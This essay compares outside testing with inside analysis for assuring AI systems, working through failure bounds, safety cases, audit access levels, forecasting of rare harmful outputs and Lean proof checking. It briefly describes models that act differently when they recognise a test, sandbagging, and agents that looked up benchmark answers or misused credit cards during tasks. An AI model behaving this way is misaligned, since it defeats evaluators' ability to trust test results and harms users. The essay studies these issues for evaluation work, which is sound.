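# Black-box and white-box confidence in AI systems: when testing from the outside is cheaper than interpreting the internals

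## What is the difference between testing a system from the outside and verifying it from the inside?

Black-box testing and white-box analysis are two ways of finding out whether a system does what it should. A black-box tester chooses inputs, runs the system and judges it by the outputs alone. A white-box analyst also examines the mechanism, which is source code in an ordinary program and an enormous collection of numbers in a modern artificial intelligence (AI) model. People who evaluate AI models borrowed these terms from software and security testing. They also face an old engineering question about how much a clean test record can establish and when somebody has to understand how the system works.

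The question matters in practice for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Developers increasingly rely on outside evaluators' results when judging whether such a model is safe to release, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Those evaluators often see only the model's inputs and outputs.

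### A function with one wrong input

*Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (Ichikawa, 2025) gives an example a few lines long. A function takes a 32-bit number and returns "true" for one of the roughly 4.3 billion possible values and "false" for the rest. Suppose it should always return "false", so that the one value triggers a bug. If a tester tried a million numbers at random, there would be a 99.98 per cent chance that every test would pass and the bug would be missed. Anyone who reads the code can see the problem in seconds, because one line compares the input with the bad value.

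Random testing, which programmers call fuzzing, quickly finds bugs that many inputs trigger, but not rare ones. Ichikawa recounts the 1990 study that gave the method its name, in which Miller and colleagues fed random characters to 88 Unix utilities and made between a quarter and a third of them crash or hang. The 2018 paper *Adaptive Grey-Box Fuzz-Testing with Thompson Sampling* notes that black-box fuzzers run very fast but take extremely long to reach deeply nested bugs. White-box tools analyse the code and solve for an input that leads down each branch, so they reach nested bugs, but they work less well as programs grow. Much of today's practice uses grey-box fuzzers, which fall between the two. They generate inputs by random mutation, but they record which parts of the code each run reached and keep the inputs that reached new parts.

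### Assurance, and two ways to earn it

Finding bugs in a system does not by itself justify the claim that few remain. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will never, or only very rarely, behave in certain harmful ways. "Rarely" has to be a number, such as once in a million demands on the system, and assurance is the work of justifying that claim. Much useful engineering does not meet this standard, because a developer can make a model much more reliable and still have no justified limit on how often it will fail.

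In safety-critical industries, engineers set out the justification as an assurance case, called a safety case when the claim concerns safety. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Its main claim might be that a railway's signals will never send two trains onto the same stretch of track. Narrower claims about the sensors, switching logic and wiring support the main claim, and test logs, proofs and inspection records support the narrower claims.

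One way to support the top claim is to run the system under realistic conditions, in tests and then in service, and count the failures. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing and nobody knows anything else about it, Bloomfield and Rushby put the odds of another *n* failure-free hours at about even. Commercial aircraft must have fewer than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and testing alone cannot show that they do.

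The other way is to understand the parts and work upwards. Engineers list the hazards, write requirements that rule them out, and divide the system into components with their own specifications. They then have to show that the specifications satisfy the requirements, that the finished components match the specifications, and that anything left over, such as the unused part of a software library, does no harm. Even then, they need separate evidence that the parts work together safely, because components that each work as specified can interact in unforeseen ways. Bloomfield and Rushby list Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447 among accidents caused wholly or partly by such interactions.

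Aircraft makers both test systems from the outside and verify them from the inside. If engineers already have strong reason to think a design has few or no faults, *n* hours of clean running support a forecast of roughly 10*n* more, and each further year of service extends it. Rushby's page at the research institute SRI International applies this point to self-driving cars. Their developers have mostly been "collecting miles", in simulation and on the road, without prior confidence in the learned parts of the design. They therefore don't get the tenfold multiplier, and a million clean miles gives them weak confidence in about a million more.

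### The older debate about transparency

The argument over whether AI systems could ever earn that prior confidence is older than today's models. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, described what he called a common view in the post *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. On this view, black-box testing gives some confidence and a system that humans can inspect allows further kinds of checking, but unfortunately many of the most useful AI methods are among the hardest to inspect. A logic-based program consists of written rules with exact meanings, which people can examine and sometimes use in mathematical proofs about the program. A neural network's behaviour is spread across its numerical connections, and an engineer learns little by looking at them.

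Muehlhauser suggested that two hundred logical rules may be easy to follow but a hundred thousand may not be, so a system can be open to inspection and still be a black box in practice. Some of the apparent transparency may also come more from the inspection tools than from the system. His post quotes the computer scientist John Fox, who warned in 1993 that a formal guarantee is only as good as the specifier's ability to foresee the conditions of use. It also quotes Bowen and Hinchey, who noted that engineers had applied formal methods to only about a tenth of CICS, a transaction-processing system often cited as a triumph of those methods.

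In the LessWrong comments on *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, one reader gave quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, as an example of code with a weakness that testing can miss and reading can reveal. Quicksort usually sorts a list of *n* items in a number of steps proportional to *n* log *n*, but for a few arrangements the number grows as *n*². A tester could try a thousand large random lists and see nothing wrong, while an attacker who had read the code could construct a bad list and bring the system to a halt. Another commenter replied that a serious black-box tester would try more than random lists and would soon find the problem. This commenter also thought that reading code is actively harmful, because reviewers learn from comments and variable names what the code is meant to do, which discourages them from testing what it does.

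The reply about quicksort is right, but it relies on decades of published work on sorting. The tester knows which lists to try because other people have already studied how the algorithm works. With an unfamiliar system, the tester has no such collection of known difficult cases, and the defender of black-box testing conceded in the same discussion that nobody yet knows how to test something so new and complicated properly from the outside.

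### Dependability and trustworthiness

What should engineers do with a component that they cannot understand in detail and cannot test enough? Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two answers.

The dependability perspective comes from aviation and similar industries. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), a short companion paper, says it requires developers and evaluators to have "near-complete understanding" of how a system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. A neural network cannot meet this condition, because training sets its internal numbers from examples, and no engineer chose them for a reason that a reviewer could check. The engineer therefore places no trust in the network and surrounds it with simpler devices that people understand, such as automatic emergency braking in a car. This needs a radar, some equations of vehicle motion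 and a narrow job, such as preventing forward collisions on highways below 80 miles an hour. Engineers can assure the brake without knowing anything about the network that steers. However, the brake's behaviour is crude, and it may brake hard needlessly and cause a collision from behind.

The trustworthiness perspective holds that careful training, analysis, testing and restriction of what the AI component may do can provide some assurance for the component itself. Its adherents accept partial understanding as evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby see a continuum between this perspective and the dependability perspective, and merit in both, but they favor dependability. They object that practitioners of the trustworthiness perspective often fail to assess realistically how bad the harms could be and how much confidence is needed that they will not occur.

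The disagreement is mainly about whether a partial understanding of a network should count as evidence in a safety case. A car's designers can avoid the question by adding a radar that detects obstacles independently of the steering network. This approach is much harder with a general-purpose language model. Its uses aren't known in advance, so nobody can list all the hazards, and a guard that could recognise subtle flaws in advice or code would probably need its own AI model. Guards can still block particular actions, but anyone who wants confidence in the model itself has to rely partly on the trustworthiness perspective.

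### What there is to see inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Its weights are numbers set during training. They stay fixed when people use the model, and they determine how it responds to any input. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, so they vary from one input to another. Each layer uses the weights to combine the previous layer's activations into new ones. The chain of thought is the reasoning that many models write in ordinary language before or between their answers and actions. It is part of the output, so people can read it without access to the internals, though a developer may withhold it. The written reasoning may not be a reliable account of how the model makes decisions.

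Some developers publish all of a model's weights. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which Reuters' *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026) reported as having 2.8 trillion parameters. Almost all of these parameters are weights. Ten days later the company put all the weights online for download, according to Lv's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026). Anyone with enough storage can look up the value of any weight.

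This makes a model an odd sort of white box. In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, a 2023 reply to two researchers who had called AI models white boxes, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes noted that an investigator can view every weight and activation and change the weights at will, which is impossible with a living brain. Yet he thought it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why a model answered "apple" rather than "banana". The designers of an aeroplane that pitches left in thin air, or the programmers of the Linux operating system, could usually explain an odd behaviour quickly. Byrnes's "decades" was a guess, and interpretability researchers have worked on the problem since, but ordinary code is still easier to explain. The bad value in Ichikawa's function is on its own line, whereas the cause of a network's misbehaviour at one particular phrase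 is spread across a great many unlabelled weights.

### Levels of access

The developer decides how much of this an evaluator can use. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into the levels below. The gradients in the third row measure how a slight change to each weight or input would alter the output. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further.

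| Level of access | What the evaluator gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Freedom to query the model and read its outputs | Test sets; hand-written attacks |
| Grey-box (partial) | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Attacks that use those probabilities as a guide |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune | Attacks guided by gradients; study of internal mechanisms; a search for dormant abilities |
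| Outside-the-box | Documents, training data, source code, findings from the developer's own tests | Checks on the data and methods; better-aimed tests |

The first three levels are cumulative, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out, while outside-the-box access is separate from them. An evaluator may have all of a model's weights but know nothing about its training data, or may have read all the training records without having access to the model's activations. Charnock and colleagues add time as a separate dimension, because an evaluator with only a few days cannot do much with deep access. They also count a visible chain of thought as part of black-box access.

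Definitions of these terms vary enough to cause confusion. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) is about investigating AI systems after an accident. It includes the training data in white-box access and uses "grey-box access" to mean logs and settings from where the model was deployed, with no view of its internals. A claim that someone had "grey-box access" therefore means little without a list of what they saw.

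### What outside testing takes for granted

One assumption behind any inference from a test record to future behaviour is that the tests resemble use. Bloomfield and Rushby require testers to draw cases at random from the operational profile, the mix of situations the system will actually meet, and to have good reason to think that the future will be like the past. Engineers can estimate that mix for a reactor's shutdown system, but for a general-purpose model it depends on what users choose to do. There are also far too many possible inputs to cover, so evaluators rely on rules of thumb about which inputs are relevant, as Casper and colleagues observe.

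The other assumption is that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. This is safe to assume of brakes and sorting routines, but one extra line of code can make a program check the date and behave well only until the testing period is over. A frontier model could behave differently in tests without such a line, because it may recognise from the content of a task that it is probably being tested. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, calls the results of black-box audits "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice, but that guarantee holds only when the system, inputs and conditions are identical to those in the audit.

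The assumptions are connected, since a system can treat tests differently only if they differ from use in some way. They still call for different remedies when they fail. A wider variety of tests helps if the existing ones just happen to be unrepresentative. But if the system's behaviour depends on the features that mark a test as a test, even a thousand more tests with those features add almost no evidence, however varied they are otherwise.

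### The cost of confidence

A natural way to compare testing from the outside with verifying from the inside is by the failure bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the evidence at a stated level of confidence. We can then compare how much computing, access and expert time, and how many runs of the system, each method needs to lower that bound for a given claim.

Ichikawa's function shows that the size of the input can determine whether testing or reading the code is more practical. At a million tests a second, a computer can try all 4.3 billion inputs in about 72 minutes, which settles the matter without an expert. If the function took a 64-bit number instead, testing every input would take more than half a million years, while a person could still read the code in a few seconds. But reading is this quick only when the code is short. Analyzing a large program takes much more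 work, and *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), a survey of the field, reports that white-box fuzzing typically has much higher overhead than black-box fuzzing.

Comparing the effort of testing with that of verification makes sense only if both support the same claim. A million passed random tests support the claim that failures are rare among inputs of that kind. They do not support the claim that no bad input exists, which someone reading the code can check directly, so tests are no substitute for someone who needs the stronger claim, however little effort they take. The comparison should also include the burden of providing access, even when no money changes hands. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer who opens a model to outsiders risks leaks and has to find staff to manage the arrangement.

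## How many tests does a given level of confidence take?

Suppose that a system has the same unknown chance, *p*, of failing on every run, and that the runs are independent of one another. One run passes with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* runs all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who has seen *n* passes and no failures wants to know how large *p* could still be. By convention, testers rule out any value of *p* that would give such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *p* gives the failure bound at 95 per cent confidence:

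*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*.

The 3 is the negative natural logarithm of 0.05, rounded up from 2.996. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. The table applies it to three failure rates, at an illustrative price of $1 a run.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Cost at $1 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | $3,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | $3 million |
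| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | $3 billion |

Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra tests than lowering the failure rate. Going from 95 to 99 per cent confidence raises the 3 to 4.6, and going to 99.9 per cent raises it to 6.9, whereas each tenfold reduction in the failure rate requires ten times as many tests. One failure during the tests raises the 3 to about 4.7, provided that nobody then changes the system. If the developer repairs the fault, the earlier results no longer apply to the new system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run without failures gives confidence that it didn't. Retraining an AI model after a bad test result is a repair of this kind.

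The runs must also be independent draws from the situations the system will meet. If a model passes all 500 tasks in a benchmark, the bound on its failure rate for similar tasks is 3/500, or 0.6 per cent. Running each task ten times measures the model's performance on those 500 tasks more precisely, but it does not lower the bound for new tasks to 3/5,000.

Even a low upper bound on the failure rate allows many failures when a model is widely used. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluators typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. Three thousand tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, which would mean a million failures a day at a billion daily queries.

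### Where "one in a billion" comes from

The bottom row of the table corresponds to the aircraft standard of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an article in the helicopter magazine *Vertical*, traces the figure to the accident record of the 1970s. Aircraft then had roughly four accidents per million hours, and about a tenth of these involved aircraft systems, or four per ten million hours. To improve on that, the target for all systems together was set at less than one per ten million hours. A large aircraft was assumed to have about a hundred failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and dividing the target equally among them gives one per billion hours for each.

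So the number is a share of the total allowed risk, calculated from round figures. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA, which regulates US aviation, keeps the values that engineers derived for Concorde because aircraft designed with them have proved acceptably safe in service. But it warns that meeting the number is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. The standard is not excessive, since Littlewood and Strigini note that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

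Littlewood and Strigini quote the certification guidance of the time, which set no numerical target for software errors because no available method could support one. It called for good practice and documentation instead. Under the UK nuclear industry's guidelines, designers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, and any further safety had to come from separate protection. A failure rate of once in 10,000 demands could be supported by 30,000 tests without a failure.

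Nobody has agreed on equivalent numbers for AI. Bloomfield and Rushby speculate that a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 might count as weak assurance, 1 in a million as modest and 1 in a billion as strong, with 1 in a trillion for risks to human existence. Testing for that last level would take three trillion runs without a failure.

### Why testing alone falls short

Butler and Finelli made the classic calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so a single copy on test would take 1.1 million years on average to fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

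They allowed one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs in service but can process them quickly in a test. If a program acts once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. A flight-control program takes in ten or more inputs a second, so its testing can't be sped up in this way.

Testing language models takes less calendar time than testing avionics, because an evaluator can run thousands of copies at once, but paying for the computing becomes a bigger constraint. Butler and Finelli also noticed that somebody has to determine whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it. Running copies in parallel does not remove this work.

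Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to examine whether engineers could fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. One program's failure rate per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. On the same trend, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the aircraft standard, and waiting for the 23rd bug to appear would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults that cause frequent failures turn up first, so each later repair removes a rarer fault and improves the system less. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

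If three separately written programs vote, and each fails independently on one input in a million, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran a million inputs through 27 versions of one program, in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, the versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. One reason is that an input that one programmer handles wrongly tends to be difficult for the others too. To find out how often the versions fail together, engineers would have to run the enormous test that redundancy was meant to avoid. The same objection applies to multiplying the failure rate of an AI model by that of a second model set to check it.

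### What a prior belief changes

These results concern a tester who knows nothing about the system except its record. Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics to add what the tester already believes. They represent that belief by two numbers, *a* and *b*. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is

((*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*))^*a*.

For a tester with no opinion, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. After *t*₀ clean hours, the formula then gives even odds of another *t*₀ clean hours, as Bloomfield and Rushby use, and the 95 per cent bound on the failure rate is again 3/*t*₀. But to be 95 per cent sure of getting through the next thousand hours without a failure, this tester would first need 19,000 clean hours.

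A strong prior belief reduces the testing needed, but nearly all of the final confidence then has to come from that belief. Littlewood and Strigini imagine a system that should have an even chance of lasting a million hours, and engineers who can test it for only a thousand. In one of their examples, the tester has to put the chance at 45.8 per cent before testing begins. A thousand hours without failure then raise it to 50 per cent, a gain of about four percentage points.

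The tenfold multiplier that Bloomfield and Rushby apply to aircraft depends on 95 per cent confidence that the system has no faults. With that confidence, 10,000 hours of testing are enough for a new aircraft type that needs 100,000 safe hours in its first year. The 95 per cent comes from examining how engineers designed and built the system. For foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind today's AI products, nobody yet has that understanding. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) concludes that the remaining black-box methods, such as random testing and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, "deliver very low confidence".

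A developer might point to its track record instead. If *n* earlier products all succeeded, Littlewood and Strigini estimate the chance that the next one will succeed as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten earlier models without a serious failure would give 11/12, or about 92 per cent. Even this estimate assumes that the new model resembles the old ones in every way that matters, which is hard to believe of a model built to do new things.

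### Doubt about the tests sets a floor

Every bound so far takes for granted that the tests resemble use. Let *d* be the probability that they don't, perhaps because the evaluators misjudged what users would ask, or because the model recognises a test and behaves differently. If the tests are representative, the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. If they are not, the clean record has no bearing on the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini offer a cautious way to handle an assumption that may be false, which is to suppose that the system fails whenever the assumption does. The overall bound is then

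(1 − *d*) × 3/*n* + *d* × 1, or about 3/*n* + *d*.

This sum is approximate because it mixes a confidence bound with a probability, but a fully Bayesian calculation has the same form. The next table shows the effect of a 1 per cent doubt.

| Clean runs | Bound with no doubt about the tests | Bound with *d* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 4% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1.0001% |

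At $1 a run, the first $300 of testing lowers the bound to 2 per cent, and an unlimited budget could only lower it to 1 per cent. Spending $3 million instead of $3,000 lowers the bound by about a tenth of a percentage point. To support a bound of one in a million, an evaluator would have to be more than 99.9999 per cent sure that the tests represent actual use, and I doubt anyone has ever had good reason to be that sure about a general-purpose model.

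The sum assumes that a model whose tests were unrepresentative would fail on every use, which is probably too pessimistic. If an evaluator could show that such a model would fail at most a tenth of the time, the floor would drop from *d* to *d*/10. But the test record can't provide the evidence for that, and more clean tests of the same sort don't reduce *d* either.

A 1 per cent doubt is large by the standards of a safety case. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied a fragment of an argument that a frontier model could not give meaningful help to cyberattackers. The fragment had seven components, and the conclusion needed all of them. To be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3 per cent confidence in each component. Seven doubts of 0.7 per cent add up to about 5 per cent, and multiplying the seven confidences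 gives nearly the same answer. If "the tests resemble real use" were one of the seven, a 1 per cent doubt about it would exceed the 0.7 per cent allowed for each component.

Barrett and colleagues thought 99.3 per cent would be very hard to reach wherever a component depends on judging uncertain future events, and they expected a complete safety case to be harder than their fragment. They noted that it might help to support a claim with several different arguments, so that it survives if one of them fails. Their 5 per cent is doubt about whether the argument holds, not a failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise want an assurance case to state both how safe the system is and how sure its assessors are of that. Adding *d* to 3/*n* crudely combines the two in one number and helps show whether to spend more money on reducing *d* or on running more tests.

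### Learning from near misses

The rule of three counts a query that had a 10 per cent chance of producing a dangerous answer the same as a query that had none, as long as both passed. Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, try to use this difference. For each query, they estimate an elicitation probability, the chance that one output sampled from the model shows the unwanted behaviour. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities rise as the number of queries grows.

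Their method converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare events such as record floods, suggests that for the highest scores, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score often falls in a straight line as that score rises. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in a small test set and extend it. The score at which the fraction reaches 1 in 100,000 is their forecast for the most dangerous of 100,000 queries, even if the test set had only 1,000.

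To check the forecasts, they generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to obtain instructions from Claude models. They forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries from samples of 100 to 1,000. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all settings, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the dangerous kind of error because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method.

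A factor of 50 is still useful here, even though it would be a poor result in most measurements. The alternative is often a test that finds no failures and gives no idea how close the model came to one. The experiments also showed that, over many queries, the chance of at least one harmful output can be high even when no single query is likely to produce one.

The savings are smaller than they first appear, because most of the experiments measured only the probability that the model would write one fixed sentence. This is quick, but it requires the model's word probabilities, a form of grey-box access, and it misses the same instructions worded differently. When the researchers sampled whole answers instead, they needed at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million runs. In 75 per cent of cases, these forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed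 more than half the time.

The method also needs near misses to extrapolate from. Ichikawa's function goes wrong for one input in 4.3 billion and shows no sign of the failure on any other input, so there is no trend to extend. The same could be true of a model that misbehaves only in response to a particular phrase. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would have cost too much. They also assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones. Their method can reduce the 3/*n* part of the bound with far fewer tests, but it doesn't change *d*.

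### Searching for failures

Random sampling is slow to find rare failures, so an evaluator can search for them instead. Automated tools adjust a prompt step by step towards the unwanted output, and human testers try whatever tricks they know. If the search finds a bad input, a few hundred runs may refute a safety claim that millions of random tests would not have refuted.

The confidence justified by an unsuccessful search for failures is much harder to quantify. The rule of three no longer applies, because the inputs are not a random sample of use. Jones and colleagues note that a search can turn up failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss common ones by looking at the wrong kind of input or settling for a prompt that is merely promising. Finding no failures therefore supports a claim only as far as there is reason to think the searchers would have found any that existed. One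 way to measure this is to plant known flaws and count how many the searchers find. Another approach is to estimate the failure rate from the model's structure without sampling outputs, which replaces test runs with analysis.

### What a run costs

A dollar a run is a fair guess for AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports 21,730 agent runs on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 each. At that price, a bound of 1 in 1,000 costs about $5,500 and a bound of 1 in a million costs about $5.5 million. The tighter bound would take 138 times as many runs as the study did.

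The cost of a complete pass through an agent benchmark varies widely. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a total of about $46,000 for 242 passes, an average of $190 each. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software-repair tasks, costs several hundred dollars, and a pass through a version that includes images costs more than $2,200 with the most expensive model listed. Longer tasks cost more because the agent reads, acts and revises many times before it finishes. Published costs also need careful reading, because *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found that those on one leaderboard differed by a factor of up to 11.7 from standardised estimates based on the amount of text processed.

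These figures cover running the agents but not judging what they did. When Kapoor and Stroebl used language models to inspect the logs, they found agents that had searched online for the benchmark instead of solving the task, and others that had misused credit cards while booking flights. A grader that looked only at the final result could have passed them. At one minute per log, a person would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work, to read three million logs. An AI grader is far cheaper, but any failures it misses weaken the bound. If it catches only half of the failures, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 6/*n*.

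If the price of a test run fell tenfold every year, the $3 million bill for a one-in-a-million bound would fall to $3,000 in three years. But an evaluator deciding whether a new frontier model is safe to release must pay for runs of that model, and can't test a cheaper one with last year's abilities instead.

Cheaper runs also don't reduce doubt about the tests. If *d* is 1 per cent, cutting the price of a run from a dollar to a cent saves $297 on the first 300 runs but leaves the floor at 1 per cent.

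## For which claims is outside testing enough?

A long record without failures is weak evidence that a model fails less than once in a million uses, but many claims are easier to test. A company may only want to know whether a model can do a certain task, or how often it misreads an invoice. A mathematician may not care about the model at all, only whether the proof it wrote is correct. For claims like these, outside testing can be enough, and it can take much less work than studying the internals.

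### Showing that a model can do something

One genuine success is enough to prove that a model can do a task, so nobody has to examine its weights to find out. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The work took 11 days. People had needed about 20 work-years to put the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the packing of spheres, into a form a computer could check, as Hales recounts in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026).

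Even a rare success is cheap to find. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of a hundred, 300 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. Those attempts would cost about $550 at $1.84 a run, the average that Kapoor and Stroebl paid. But no number of failures proves that a model cannot do something. If all 300 attempts fail, the tester learns only that the model succeeds less than about 1 per cent of the time with those instructions, tools and time limits. The model might do much better with others, or it might be sandbagging, which means concealing an ability by underperforming on the test.

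Mathematicians are used to this asymmetry between finding a counterexample and proving that none exists. According to the Collatz conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Extensive testing has produced no counterexample, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) notes, but mathematicians don't count that as a proof.

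Lean relies on a kernel, a small program that checks every proof. For years, people found very few kernel bugs that could let a false proof through. Breitner, a Lean developer, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that discoveries spiked briefly in 2026, after powerful AI models began searching. People had found so few bugs before then partly because of the limits of their own ability to search. Evaluators who fail to get a model to help with a biological weapon have the same problem, because a more skilled team may succeed later.

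A correct answer is weak evidence of ability if the model could have guessed or recalled it. A random guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, and a model may have memorised a published solution.

### Measuring frequent mistakes

Outside testing also works well for ordinary mistakes in a fixed job, if the mistakes are common and someone can recognise them. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a workflow that uses a language model to extract data from materials science papers, and about 90 per cent of its entries are correct. If a company used such a workflow on its own papers and 10 per cent of the entries were wrong, checking 29 random entries would give a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one error, and checking 400 would measure the error rate to within about three percentage points. At a minute an entry, one person could check 400 in less than seven hours.

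The entries must come from the company's actual work. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that statistical testing may be enough for uses that need only modest confidence, but they warn that the usual benchmarks aren't statistically valid tests. If the model's job is fixed, the company can let it work and then check a random sample of entries. The tests are then real uses, and the model can't tell which entries somebody will check. This removes most of the doubt that limited how low the failure bound could go, at least until the work or the model changes. Checking afterwards is acceptable only where the company can tolerate the errors that nobody catches.

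Some errors are easy to miss even when a reviewer checks a sample of outputs. OpenAI's speech-to-text system Whisper can add phrases that nobody spoke, so a medical record may list an extra drug as prescribed. A reviewer reading the transcript may miss this error unless they compare it with the recording.

Other faults show up only when a tester compares outputs. A single biased loan decision can look like a fair one, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running the same case with a different race or gender and comparing the decisions. This test requires no knowledge of the internals, but it can miss bias that enters through a substitute for race, such as a postcode. Removing race from the training data has the same weakness.

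### A proof that anyone can check

Some outputs can be checked completely even if their source is unreliable. The clearest example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. The proof had 175,187 Lean files and about 17 million lines, which nobody could have read in a day. The communities around Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it as correct the day after its release.

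The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for believing that Alpöge's code proves the hypothesis. The formal statement in Mathlib means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people reported. Two independent comparison tools confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

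Checking the proof took little computing. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checker took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and a faster one took just over three minutes on 64, or about 37 and 3.5 thread-hours.

A proof that passes a sound checker is valid regardless of what happened inside Claude while it worked on the proof, or whether its written reasoning was honest. The checker rejects false steps whether they are deliberate or mistaken. We also don't need a bound on how often the model fails. If Claude wrote a hundred bad proofs for every good one, the checker would reject the bad ones, and only the computation would be wasted.

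Mathematicians were sure of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis before they could follow its proof, let alone explain the network that had found it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks and began a guide for human readers. Two days after the announcement, the guide had 265 pages and still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove.

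### The statement, the checker and the axioms

A proof checker confirms only that the code proves the formal statement, so anyone who accepts the result still has to trust that the statement expresses the intended claim. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to judging such claims, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. This version states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

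The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published a formal statement of it 16 months before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit Claude. Other statements are much harder to check. The formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem about symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most difficult ones carefully. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

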